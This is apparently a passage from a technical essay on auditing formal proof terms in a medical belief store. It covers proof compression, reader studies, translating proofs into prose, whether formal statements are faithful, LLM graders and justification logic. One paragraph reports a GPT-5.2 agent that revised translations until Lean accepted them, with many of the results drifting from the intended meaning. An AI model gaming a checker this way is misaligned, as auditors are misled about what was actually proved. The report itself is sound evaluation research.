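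Realised compression is the share of the available saving that an author achieved. To find the available saving, Aryal removed every intermediate claim, looked for identical pieces, and named each piece wherever this made the proof shorter. If a library has two proofs, one in the 16-step version above and one that writes out all 32 steps, then its authors achieved one of the two available bits, and the library realises 50%.

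| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available compression realised, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Available compression realised, proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs that are larger with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |

OpenAI's model therefore wastes space by naming claims that it uses only once and repeating arguments that it could have named.

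The table lists automation separately because tactics generate parts of a term that no author composed. For example, the tactic `omega`, which settles questions of integer arithmetic, adds a certificate to the term, which is a detailed proof that its answer is right. `decide` instead leaves the checker to repeat a calculation. Certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% in mathlib's. They often contain repeated pieces, which an author can't name.

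One of the most repetitive terms, from mathlib, proves that the Cartan matrix of E8 has determinant 1. The matrix is a table of 64 whole numbers that describes an exceptional structure in algebra. The term has 561,653 steps when written without intermediate claims. The author's own intermediate claims do not shorten it, because a tactic produced the same pieces many times. Naming the repeated pieces would reduce the term to 21,052 steps, and storing each distinct piece once would reduce it to 8,156.

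A reader wouldn't learn why the determinant of E8 is 1 even from 8,156 steps. A mathematician might point out that E8 belongs to a family whose determinants from E4 to E8 are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each twice the previous minus the one before that. Calculating a single determinant doesn't reveal this pattern, however compactly a computer stores the calculation.

Several of the differences between OpenAI's proofs and human ones disappeared under closer examination:

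- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's mostly because they call more automation, and the human research projects are about as long.
- OpenAI's own intermediate claims offer slightly more scope for compression than mathlib's, but not in proofs without automation.
- Unused hypotheses are as common in the human research projects as in OpenAI's.
- OpenAI's model seemed better than mathlib's contributors at shortening projects by reusing lemmas, until Aryal increased the sample from 67 projects to 94.

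After Aryal collapsed each certificate into one step, OpenAI's proofs still had needless claims and low realised compression. Their mix of steps also remained unusual, though this could reflect differences in subject matter.

The percentages are also shares of a small total. Even perfect sharing could halve only about 2% of mathlib's proofs.

Aryal measured the length of terms, not how well readers understood them, and a shorter term isn't always clearer. In Ana's store, `d2` uses `d1 : BleedRisk ana` only once, so by this measure naming `d1` wastes space, even though a doctor would learn the most from that step. Mathlib's contributors use 74% of their intermediate claims only once, and presumably state these claims to help organise the argument. The measure also counts only identical pieces as repetition, so it leaves out the benefit of general lemmas that apply to different cases.

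Readers also depend on names, which don't affect the checker. If someone replaced `BleedRisk` with `P17` throughout the store, every term would still check. Aryal trained a simple language model on mathlib's source files and found OpenAI's files harder to predict, with names accounting for 76% of the difference. Much of the difference may be house style, since the human research projects were also harder to predict than mathlib.

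### Experiments with readers

Much of the research on how people read computer-generated proofs concerns ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field, often written in the language OWL. In this area, "justification" means a minimal set of premises that implies a conclusion, without the steps in between. These premises can be enough to find a mistake, but people don't always see how they combine. For example, if Ana takes only safe drugs, it doesn't follow that she takes a safe drug, because she may take no drugs at all. *In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) mentions this pattern as one that may surprise users.

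In 2011, Matthew Horridge and colleagues proposed a score for how hard an OWL justification is to understand, and tested it on people. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) uses a score of this kind for the individual steps of a proof, along with the proof's size, depth and branching. Three methods of generating proofs produced substantially different proofs even for a simple conclusion, so how hard a proof is to read depends partly on the software that generates it.

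Alrabbaa and colleagues ran four studies of proofs displayed as text or as trees:

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 students with basic knowledge of logic | Think aloud while reading four medical proofs, in long and short versions of each format | They rated short proofs as easier. Format and experience with logic made no significant difference to the ratings. |
| 101 people recruited online | Decide which statements follow from others, fill a gap in a proof tree, and take a general reasoning test | The reasoning test accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on the logic tasks. |
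| 173 people recruited online | Answer questions about four proofs, with static and interactive versions of each format | Scores didn't differ significantly by format, though participants ranked trees as more comprehensible. The average was 2.4 out of 12. |
| 108 people recruited online | Answer questions about two proofs, all in one format | The average was 2.3 out of 6. The reasoning test didn't predict scores, so the team dropped its planned comparison. |

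One of the medical proofs reached the absurd conclusion that amputating a finger is amputating the whole hand. Some students spotted the suspicious premise at once, without reading the proof. The team therefore used invented words in the third study, in sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". This stopped participants from relying on prior knowledge, but a doctor auditing Ana's store would rely on it. Most participants in the third study had never worked with propositional logic, and some online participants seem to have rushed. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a trained auditor would do with familiar material.

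The results suggest that a reader's preference for a format is a poor guide to understanding. *STL* (2023) compared formulas, text and trees as ways to present formal specifications of how a system should behave. Participants tended to prefer text, but again their performance didn't differ significantly between formats. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with description logics, the family of logics behind OWL, compared pairs of generated proofs. They favoured shorter proofs with simpler steps in two tasks, but their opinions varied in others.

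Alrabbaa and colleagues didn't test whether people understand a conclusion better from a proof than from its premises alone. They suggest this comparison for future work and expect a larger effect than they found between proof formats. If a list of premises were just as informative to readers, the main reason for a belief store to keep the rest of the term would be to let a machine check it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that links ordinary written proofs to Lean versions. A reader can choose a number and see every step worked out for it, or click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on. If the number violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the tool marks the step that fails. Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with the tool and another pair with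 the written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair and later answered questions from memory.

One theorem was that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof calls the product of the outer factors p, so that p = n(n+3). The inner factors then multiply to p + 2, and p(p+2) + 1 = (p+1)². The students had to say how to generalise the theorem. A student with a middling score in the linked-proof group answered that the spacing between the factors can change if the number added at the end changes too. This is right, since for a spacing of r the number to add is r⁴, and it shows a grasp of why the theorem holds. A student with a middling score in the chatbot group kept the "+ 1" whatever the spacing.

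On four such questions per pair, students averaged 2.59 out of 3 after using the linked proofs and 1.67 after using the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool each student had used preferred the linked-proof group's descriptions of the proof in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. The groups were about equally good at putting scrambled steps back in order.

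The study was small and used simple algebra. Several of the study's questions closely matched the tool's features, such as those about dependencies between steps, and students with the chatbot asked it fewer than three questions on average. Most importantly for belief stores, the students read prose and worked examples, not proof terms. The experiment supports using a formal proof to generate explanations, which is different from showing readers the proof itself. Proof terms could help generate those explanations. The tool found dependencies by comparing Lean's state before and after each step, and in one proof it recovered 19 of 22 correctly. Kambhamettu and colleagues plan to analyse the proof terms directly instead.

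### Turning terms into prose

A program can also translate the term itself into sentences. Coscoy, Kahn and Théry did this for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, in *Extracting text from proofs* (1995). An old page of the Coq manual, *Activating Natural*, describes a command that printed proofs in English or French.

The basic method is to have a phrase for every way of building a term. Applying a rule becomes "by r1, …", and a λ that introduces an assumption becomes "suppose that …". For Ana, such a program might print:

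> Ana takes warfarin (e1), and warfarin is a blood thinner (e2). By r1, Ana is at risk of bleeding. By r2, Ana should avoid ibuprofen.

A translator that works from the proof term avoids any trial and error in the tactics that built it, but it has to describe every small step those tactics produced. For the E8 proof, that could mean hundreds of thousands of sentences. *Coqatoo* (2017), a later translator for Coq, works from high-level proofs instead. By then, the programs implementing Coscoy and colleagues' algorithm were no longer available or maintained.

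Language models write more naturally and can leave out routine steps. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) describes a system that puts each step into words and then summarises the results at each level of the proof's structure. On formal versions of university-level proofs, the output captured 86% of the key points. An auditor would want to know which points were missing, since they could include a doubtful premise.

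*AIProver* (2026) explains why translating formal proofs into prose is easier than the reverse. The formal version includes every hypothesis and names every fact it uses, so the model doesn't have to guess what the author left unsaid. The model's errors are mostly omissions and paraphrases that change the meaning. In *AIProver*, a second language model compares the two versions to catch these errors, but it can make mistakes too.

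Translating by fixed rules offers a stronger guarantee. *Mathematics and Proof Presentation in Pcoq* describes the generated text as a layout of the same data that Coq uses to record the proof. The same term always produces the same text, so someone can review the rules once instead of every translation. The prose is often criticised as stiff, but *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) argues that a rule-based translator can cover the whole formal language, much as a compiler does, and still be fluent. It suggests having a language model find a proof, a proof assistant check it and a rule-based program explain the result.

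There is no such guarantee for free prose. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) notes that the field lacks a precise, checkable definition of when a formal proof follows a written one. It proposes dividing the written proof into segments and formalising each separately, and demonstrates the method for Euclidean geometry.

Without such matching, a valid proof can accompany an explanation of a different proof. Kambhamettu and colleagues found an example in the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The written proof factored n² − 1 into (n+1)(n−1), while the Lean proof substituted 2k + 1 for n. Both arguments are correct, but someone who read only the prose would be wrong about which one Lean had checked. Translating the prose back into Lean might not reveal the mismatch, because the result could be another valid proof of the same theorem.

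A belief store could show a language model's summary first and let the auditor open the rule-generated sentences behind it, each linked to the part of the proof term it describes. A simple program could also check that the summary mentions every premise constant in the term.

That program would not catch additions. Asked to explain `r0 ana e1`, a language model might well write that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding and that ibuprofen makes it worse. This is true, and a doctor would find it more useful than the rule-generated version, "Ana takes warfarin (e1), so by r0 she should avoid ibuprofen." But the reason would come from the model's training, and an auditor who read it would think the store contained a rule about bleeding.

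## Does the formal statement mean what the auditor takes it to mean?

Even without a language model, names like `BleedRisk` and `Avoid` are enough to make a reader supply a reason that the store lacks, because anyone who knows some medicine reads them with that knowledge in mind. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about such names. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later quoted the passage in a paper on fallacies about AI.

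### Renaming Avoid to G17

The remedy is easy to try on Ana's store. Replace `Avoid` with `G17` everywhere:

```
r2 : for all p, BleedRisk p → G17 p ibuprofen
d2 : G17 ana ibuprofen   :=  r2 ana d1
```

Every check still passes, as it would if `P17` replaced `BleedRisk`, because the checker tests only whether a term has a given type, not whether the type describes the world correctly. The auditor now knows that Ana stands in the relation G17 to ibuprofen if the four premises hold, but not whether this is a reason not to give her ibuprofen.

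With the other names gone too, the term fits quite different subjects. If `Takes` means "has borrowed", `Thinner` means "is overdue", `BleedRisk` means "owes a fine" and `G17` means "may not borrow", then warfarin and ibuprofen stand for two library books, and the same term proves that Ana may not borrow the second one.

A valid proof term guarantees that any reading that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. The auditor has to use the same reading for the premises and the conclusion. If whoever entered `r2` used `Avoid` to mean "don't take without asking a doctor", and the auditor reads it in the conclusion as "never take", the guarantee no longer applies. The auditor therefore also needs statement fidelity, which requires the formal proposition, with its definitions, to mean what its reader takes it to mean.

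### A definition that is true of everyone

So far `Avoid` has been a declared name with no definition. Suppose the designer of the store gives it one:

```
Avoid p d  :=  there is a dose n such that Harms p d n
```

The new definition was meant to pick out drugs that could hurt the patient, but it holds for every patient and every drug, including the ones the patient needs, because any drug harms anyone in a large enough dose. The term `r2 ana (r1 ana warfarin e1 e2)` still checks and uses the same four premises. An auditor looking for a false premise wouldn't find one, because the new definition makes `r2` trivially true.

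The disputed proof of the Riemann hypothesis also contained a trivially true condition, but it appeared only inside the proof. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that to find out what a finished proof establishes, an auditor has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. The auditor can skip the proved lemmas, because even a bizarre lemma can't change the meaning of the theorem it helps to prove.

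Weak or altered definitions are often accidental. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so a number divided by zero gives 0. Mickus and Petkevičius found an expression for the seventh root of 12 that evaluated to 1, because Lean treated the exponent 1/7 as whole-number division and rounded it down to 0. Division by zero could cause a similar error in a medical store. If it calculated a dose per kilogram for a patient whose weight someone had entered as 0, it would get 0 mg per kilogram, which is below every safety limit.

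A formal statement can also put "for all" and "there is" in the wrong order. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The project was one of the most careful formalisations of its time. The proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended statement has one number c that works for all packings, but Scharf pointed out in 2017 that Hales's version lets c depend on the packing.

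### Why more checking doesn't close the gap

James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program that runs on a physical machine. Kallel and El Louadi extend the argument from machines to meanings. Suppose the clinic wants a mechanical check that `Avoid` captures the advice in its guideline:

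1. A checker compares only formal objects, so somebody has to write the guideline's advice as a formal definition, say `Avoid'`.
2. The checker can then confirm a proof that `Avoid` and `Avoid'` agree for every patient and drug.
3. Whether `Avoid'` captures the guideline is the question the clinic started with.

Adding `Avoid''` only raises the same question about `Avoid''`. The regress stops when somebody judges, without a proof, that a formula means the same as a natural-language sentence.

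The regress argument seems right about proof, but it doesn't support Kallel and El Louadi's further conclusion that a human has to make the judgment because no machine can, even in principle. The regress rules out checks that work by derivation, and a language model that reads the guideline next to the definition isn't deriving anything. Like a person, it may judge well or badly, and how well it judges has to be tested by experiment.

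Even without a proof, the auditor can have evidence that the formal statement means what they take it to mean. Ten computer scientists objected in a joint letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), described the problem as a general one in applied mathematics. There is usually no way to prove that a mathematical model fits the thing it models, but people can have good evidence that it does, mostly from the success of its predictions. Barwise called forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification. An auditor commits this fallacy by treating `Avoid ana ibuprofen` as medical advice without asking how `Avoid` relates to such advice.

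In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) turn the impossibility claim into a theorem. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If there is no such n, then r doesn't exist and the remark has no faithful translation. Deciding in general whether n exists is harder than the halting problem. Yet a program that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it will succeed whether or not n exists. For example, the equation x + y = n has a solution in natural numbers for every n, so no n fits the textbook's definition. But Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0 by default, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

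The theorem shows that no translator can treat every such text correctly. But a translator could still put "if there is such an n" in front of the remark, so that an auditor can see that n may not exist. The phrase "the blood thinner Ana takes" needs the same kind of condition, since it presupposes that she takes exactly one.

### Definitions that many people have read

The regress has to stop somewhere, and it should stop at a definition that many experts have examined. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17.4 million lines long. Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, so the auditors could use software to confirm that the proof's statement matched it, and nobody had to read the lemmas to know what the proof established.

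Such a definition isn't always available for a new result. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Kallel and El Louadi measured the files. The proofs took up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the 55.6 KB of statements, which somebody has to read. Reading the statements is harder than these sizes suggest, because the 38 theorem statements relied on 218 definitions written specially for them, even though every file imported the whole of Mathlib. A result about spherical codes used 60 of these definitions for four theorems. One on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, had its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. The count treats all definitions as equally hard to check and comes from a single release, but it shows that a short statement can require a specialist to check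 it.

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them. A critic objected that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. The formal statement includes this property, defined in the standard way, and Lean had accepted a proof that the groups have it. So unless the checker was wrong, the objection could be right only if there was a mistake in the statement's 22 local definitions. The statement is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader, but four weeks later they could find no public sign that a qualified specialist had done it. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by an AI agent.

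*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that Zhou independently found a counterexample, so the conjecture is false regardless of how the formal definitions are written. But Zhou's counterexample is one pair of groups, while OpenAI's theorem asserts an infinite family, so the counterexample doesn't by itself support the formal statement.

### Tests and second versions

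A definition can also be tested on cases where the answer is known. If doctors agree that Ana may take paracetamol, a good definition of `Avoid` should allow the store to prove

```
Avoid ana paracetamol → False
```

The definition in terms of doses fails this test, because paracetamol is harmful in some dose.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests Lean statements without needing knowledge of the subject. The tool looks for a counterexample to a statement, checks whether the statement's hypotheses contradict one another, and tries to prove the statement with each hypothesis removed in turn. If Ana's store also recorded that every drug is harmful in some dose, the last test would expose the weak definition, because the warning about ibuprofen could be proved without assuming any risk of bleeding.

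On 1,527 statements that people had already labelled as faithful or not, a counterexample or contradiction almost always indicated a real fault. Only two of the 47 that the tool found disagreed with the labels, and even those two statements were false when n = 0. But the tests found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the rest were true and consistent statements about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the original text can reveal.

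Two teams can also write definitions separately and prove them equivalent. Theorems need more care, because any two proved statements trivially imply each other. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, therefore required each proof of an implication to make real use of the statement it started from. They took 40 Lean translations that an expert had confirmed and tried to prove other translations of the same sentences equivalent to them. They succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs, including all 46 in which the wording was essentially the same and 67 of the 137 in which it wasn't. The remaining pairs may also be equivalent, because the proof search was limited.

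In this experiment the expert judged the meaning, and the equivalence proofs extended that judgment to translations the expert hadn't read. Without such a judgment, equivalence shows only that two authors agree. For example, two teams at the clinic could both define `Avoid` in terms of harmful doses and prove their definitions equivalent in one line.

### Language models as readers

Comparing statements by hand takes time, and progress reports often leave it out. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten "missions" on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI systems formalise mathematics together. All ten concern faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. The platform marked five missions as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two proved it only for fixed numbers or finite tables. Across the missions, 88% of the individual entries were labelled "Proved", but that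 figure is a poor measure of how many missions were fully proved. During the same project, an AI agent proved several correct lemmas about the number 1152 but mistook it for a count of input vectors, when it is the count of a polynomial's coefficients.

Only one person judged the statements, so nobody knows how often a second auditor would have disagreed. Mickus and Petkevičius allow language models to screen statements first but want a person to confirm the match. They cite error rates from LeanTrail, a tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026). For each definition or theorem in a paper, LeanTrail retrieves candidates from the Lean files, a language model decides whether one of them has the same meaning, and ordinary software checks whether its proof is complete. The model isn't shown the result of that check, so it can misjudge a statement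 but can't make an unfinished proof look finished.

They tested two models three times each on 98 items from three projects:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Items given the right status | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Reports of "Formalized" that were wrong | 17.9% | none |
| Formalized items that the model recognised | 85.7% | 52.4% |

The models are about equally accurate overall but make opposite mistakes. Gemini sometimes accepted a weakened theorem, while GPT-6 Sol rejected good ones over differences that the human annotators thought immaterial, such as a rounded threshold. Rejecting a good theorem is the safer mistake for an auditor, though it leaves more to read. The bottom row has little data because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised. GPT-6 Sol's 52.4% is 11 correct verdicts out of 21.

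Zhang and colleagues asked two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade each translation and accepted it only if both gave at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations, the verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. The reviewers upheld 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. The second model added little, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted nearly 99% of the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. The human standard also varied, since pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases.

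In the same study, a GPT-5.2 agent used Lean's error messages and other tools to revise its translations of 227 university-level statements to try to get Lean to accept them. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the two graders accepted only 57.7%. Lean's feedback raised the share of translations that compiled, but nearly half of that increase came from translations that the graders judged unfaithful to the original meaning. An agent that revises rules for a belief store until a checker accepts them may well drift from the intended meaning in the same way.

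Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it worked without tools. A closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations, so most of the rejections were the grader's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a reviewer and a translator, which is a reason for some caution about the review's count.

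Whoever makes the comparison also needs an accurate copy of the text. Sienicki and Sienicki report that an early review found an apparent error in one of OpenAI's ten results. The formula in the paper had a bar, meaning "not", over one symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer had refuted a different formula from the one in the paper.

### Predicates with no library

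Engineering falls between mathematics and Ana's clinic. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) formalised results on estimating a system's behaviour from its measured inputs and outputs. They built on Mathlib, but had to define their own signals and models and compare the formal statements with the originals by hand. They also corrected a well-known textbook lemma on recovering noise from a filtered signal. Its wording suggests that it holds for every possible noise sequence, but it holds only with probability one. Formalisation might help a clinic in the same way, because whoever defines `Avoid` has to decide whether it means "never" or "not without asking".

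However, most everyday predicates are never defined. Medicine has some shared vocabularies, such as the ontology GALEN, but a typical store declares `Takes` and `Avoid` without defining them and depends on people using them consistently. The auditor then has no definition to unfold, and the test about paracetamol can't be proved from the meaning of `Avoid`. It could only be added to the store as another premise.

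Records of past reviews lose some of their value too. Che and colleagues' tool stores each reviewer's decision with a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition beneath it. In a test on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions with 12,898 simulated reviews, the tool sent 118 back because a fingerprint had changed. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of these. If the clinic's doctors gradually start using `Avoid` for milder warnings, no definition changes, so the fingerprints can't detect the shift.

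The favourable ratio of proof to statement doesn't carry over directly to belief stores, because it assumes that only the final theorem matters. Bastounis and colleagues found that a lemma in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow makes a stronger claim than the corresponding Lean result, which needs bounds on five extra derivatives where the lemma needs four. Anyone who cites that lemma as verified is mistaken, even if the main theorem is sound. In a belief store every derived fact is like that lemma, since somebody may act on `d1` without looking at `d2`. But a store with a million facts may use only forty predicates, and an auditor who settles what those mean has done most of the reading. The auditor can check the rest by sampling, as Barwise's account suggests, for example by asking a doctor about each of fifty patients for whom the store derives `Avoid`.

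Undefined names also allow a mistake that a shared definition would prevent. The pharmacy that entered `e1 : Takes ana warfarin` knows only that Ana collected the tablets. The guideline behind `r1` is about people who swallow them. Each premise is true as its author meant it, and the term `r1 ana warfarin e1 e2` checks, but the conclusion that Ana is at risk doesn't follow if the tablets are still in her cupboard. The repair is to use two predicates, with a rule to connect them:

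```
e1 : Collected ana warfarin
r7 : for all p and d, Collected p d → Takes p d
```

The proof of Ana's risk now has to use `r7`, so an auditor who lists the proof's premises will find the assumption that people take the medicine they collect.

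## What stands behind the premises at which a proof term ends?

With `r7` in the store, the argument that Ana is at risk goes back to `e1 : Collected ana warfarin` and stops there, because the context gives `e1` a type but no body for an auditor to unfold. To keep the terms short, let `e1` again have the type `Takes ana warfarin`. The proof term `r1 ana warfarin e1 e2` is the same string of symbols whether a nurse watched Ana swallow the tablet or a program guessed the drug from a blurred photograph of a bottle.

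### What a store can attach to a premise

A store can keep more than a type with each premise constant:

| Attached to `e1` | What an auditor learns | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source | whom to ask | the pharmacy may have confused two patients |
| Time of entry | how old the record is | Ana may have stopped taking the drug since |
| Digital signature | whose key signed this statement | the signer may be mistaken, or someone may have stolen the key |
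| Classifier output, such as "warfarin, 0.97" | what a program made of the photograph | the program may have misread it, and 0.97 may not match its real error rate |

None of these makes the premise true. Vaughan and colleagues treat even a signature, which looks the most like a proof, as irrefutable evidence only that a principal made an assertion.

The store can keep such details beside the term, where the checker ignores them, or put them in the type. Suppose a program read the label on Ana's bottle. The store could record what the program read and add a rule that connects the reading to the patient:

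```
e1 : Read ana warfarin
r8 : for all p and d, Read p d → Takes p d
```

Now `e1` is almost certainly true, because the program did return that answer. The doubtful premise is now `r8`, which is false if the program has ever made a mistake. If the store also records such a mistake, its premises contradict one another.

### A logic of reasons

Justification logic is a family of formal systems for reasoning about which reasons support which statements. Philosophers have traditionally described knowledge as justified true belief, but the usual logic of knowledge, based on Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, covers only truth and belief. In that logic, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation the agent can't rule out. Sergei Artemov introduced the first justification logic, the Logic of Proofs, in 1995 to describe mathematical proofs, and later applied the idea to knowledge in general.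 Artemov and Fitting, in *Justification Logic*, present it as a way to track the evidence for statements, but it can't be used to judge that evidence. Artemov (2008), in *The Logic of Justification*, says that formal methods don't solve philosophical problems directly, but help people analyse their assumptions and draw correct conclusions from them.

The basic formula is `t : F`, read "t is a justification for F". Two kinds of axiom describe how justifications combine:

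```
application:   s : (F → G)  →  (t : F  →  [s·t] : G)
sum:           s : F → [s+t] : F      and      t : F → [s+t] : F
```

Application combines a reason for "if F then G" with a reason for F. If `r1'` is the rule `r1` applied to Ana and warfarin, using the axiom twice gives

```
r1'             : Takes ana warfarin → Thinner warfarin → BleedRisk ana
[r1'·e1]        : Thinner warfarin → BleedRisk ana
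[[r1'·e1]·e2]   : BleedRisk ana
```

The sum `s+t` pools the evidence in `s` and `t`. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) compares it to a set of two encyclopedia volumes, which justifies a statement if either volume does.

Justifications start with constants, which stand for reasons that the system doesn't analyse. A constant specification lists which constants justify which axioms of the logic. If the list is empty, the logic describes a completely sceptical agent, for whom no formula `t : F` is provable. The agent can still reach conditional conclusions, such as "if x justifies A and y justifies B, then t justifies F". A belief store is in much the same position, because its terms prove their conclusions only relative to Γ.

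*Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (2017) distinguishes injective specifications, in which each constant justifies at most one axiom, from total ones, in which every constant justifies every axiom. A typed context resembles an injective specification, since each name has one type. With a total specification, an auditor would learn nothing from seeing which constant a proof used.

One further axiom, factivity, separates the reasons that can give knowledge from those that may only give belief:

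```
factivity:   t : F → F
```

The principle that if t is a reason for F, then F is true holds for mathematical proofs but not for pharmacy records. Basic justification logic leaves this principle out, so an agent can have a reason for something false. In the standard models, an agent believes F for reason t if t is admissible evidence for F and F is true in every situation the agent considers possible. As in a court, evidence can be admissible before anyone has weighed it.

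A typed store has factivity built in. Once someone declares `e1 : Takes ana warfarin`, every later term can use the proposition as a fact. To record a reason for the proposition without committing the store to its truth, the designer has to change the proposition, for example to `Pharmacy says Takes ana warfarin`.

### The red barn

Philosophers use a story due to Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke to test theories of knowledge. A driver passes through an area with many papier-mâché barns without knowing they are there. None of the fakes is red, and the driver looks at a real red barn. Intuitively, the driver doesn't know from its shape that it is a barn, since a fake would have looked the same, but does know that it is a red barn. This is awkward because every red barn is a barn.

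Write B for "it is a barn" and R for "it is red". A logic with a single belief operator □ has three relevant formulas: □B, □(B ∧ R) and □(B ∧ R → B). According to the story, the last two are knowledge and □B isn't, although □B follows from them. Justification logic gives the driver's reasons separate names:

```
u : B                 the driver's reason from the shape
v : (B ∧ R)           the driver's reason from the shape and colour
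a : (B ∧ R → B)       a reason for a truth of logic
```

The application axiom gives `[a·v] : B`. The driver therefore has two reasons to believe B, `u` and `a·v`. The belief based on `u` remains a mere belief, but the one based on `a·v` is knowledge, so knowledge still extends to what follows from it.

A typed store could record the same two reasons as the terms `u` and `fst v`, where `fst` takes the first part of a pair. An auditor who learns about the fake barns can then reject `u` and keep `fst v`, unless the store has applied proof irrelevance and discarded `fst v` as a duplicate of `u`.

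The formulas don't show which reason is the good one, because that depends on a fact about the neighbourhood, which the story supplies. The form of the evidence doesn't show this either, since `v` is the more reliable reason even though it supports the bolder claim.

Bertrand Russell gave a related example in 1912. Someone correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with B, but thinks he was Balfour, when he was Campbell-Bannerman. Let B now be the statement about the name, `w` the wrong reason for believing it and `r` the right one, and assume `w : B`, `r : B` and `r : B → B`. The last two assumptions imply B. Since B is true, `w : B → B` is true as well, and the wrong reason appears to be factive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy drops the assumption `r : B` and describes a situation in which the other two assumptions hold but B is false. This shows that the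 apparent factivity of `w` depended on the assumption that `r` justifies B.

An auditor can make the same mistake with records by taking a correct conclusion as confirmation of the record behind it. A blood test may confirm that Ana is at risk of bleeding even if the pharmacy record belongs to another Ana. To find out whether the pharmacy is reliable, the auditor needs to check what Ana takes.

### How these terms differ from Curry–Howard terms

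Application works the same way in both traditions, but standard justification terms have no λ. They record proofs that start from axioms and use only the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B". The Curry–Howard term for A → A is `λx. x`. A standard justification term for it is `[[c1·c2]·c3]`, where the constants justify three instances of the axioms for implication. Terms of this kind are close to Curry's observation of 1934, and the λ comes from Howard's version of the correspondence. Ghilezan and Padhiar (2026), in *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus*, remove the difference by using typed λ-terms as the justifications. They give axioms and rules for this logic and prove a normalisation result for part of it.

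A larger difference is that justification logic treats `t : F` as a formula, so it can be negated, appear after "if" or have a justification of its own. For example, `s : (e1 : Takes ana warfarin)` could mean that an inspection report `s` supports accepting `e1` as evidence that Ana takes warfarin. In ordinary type theory, `e1 : Takes ana warfarin` is a judgment about the term rather than a proposition, so an inspection report can't support it within the theory unless the designer adds a proposition for that purpose.

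Justification logic has also led to programming languages that record how their programs run. *Strongly Normalizing Audited Computation* (2017) describes an early calculus by Artemov and Bonelli that kept "trails" of computation, which programs couldn't read. In the language Ricciotti and Cheney study in *Explicit Auditing* (2018), a running program can inspect its trail, with security and scientific computing as intended uses. Because trails grow quickly and need normalising after every step of a computation, Ricciotti and Cheney designed an abstract machine that handles them more efficiently, for an untyped version of the language. A trail would show how a program turned Ana's record into a warning, but not whether the record was right.

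### Agents that miss some consequences

Reasons can also be conditional on later news. *Revisable Justified Belief*, by Baltag, Renne and Smets, uses formulas written `t :^ψ φ`, in which t is the agent's reason for believing φ after a revision by ψ. Ana's earlier bleed, for instance, would be a reason to think her at risk even after learning that she doesn't take warfarin:

```
(r3·e5) :^(not Takes ana warfarin)  BleedRisk ana
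```

The theorems of this logic provably correspond exactly to those of an existing logic of conditional belief, which is a version of AGM. An auditor could use such formulas to ask in advance what would survive a correction.

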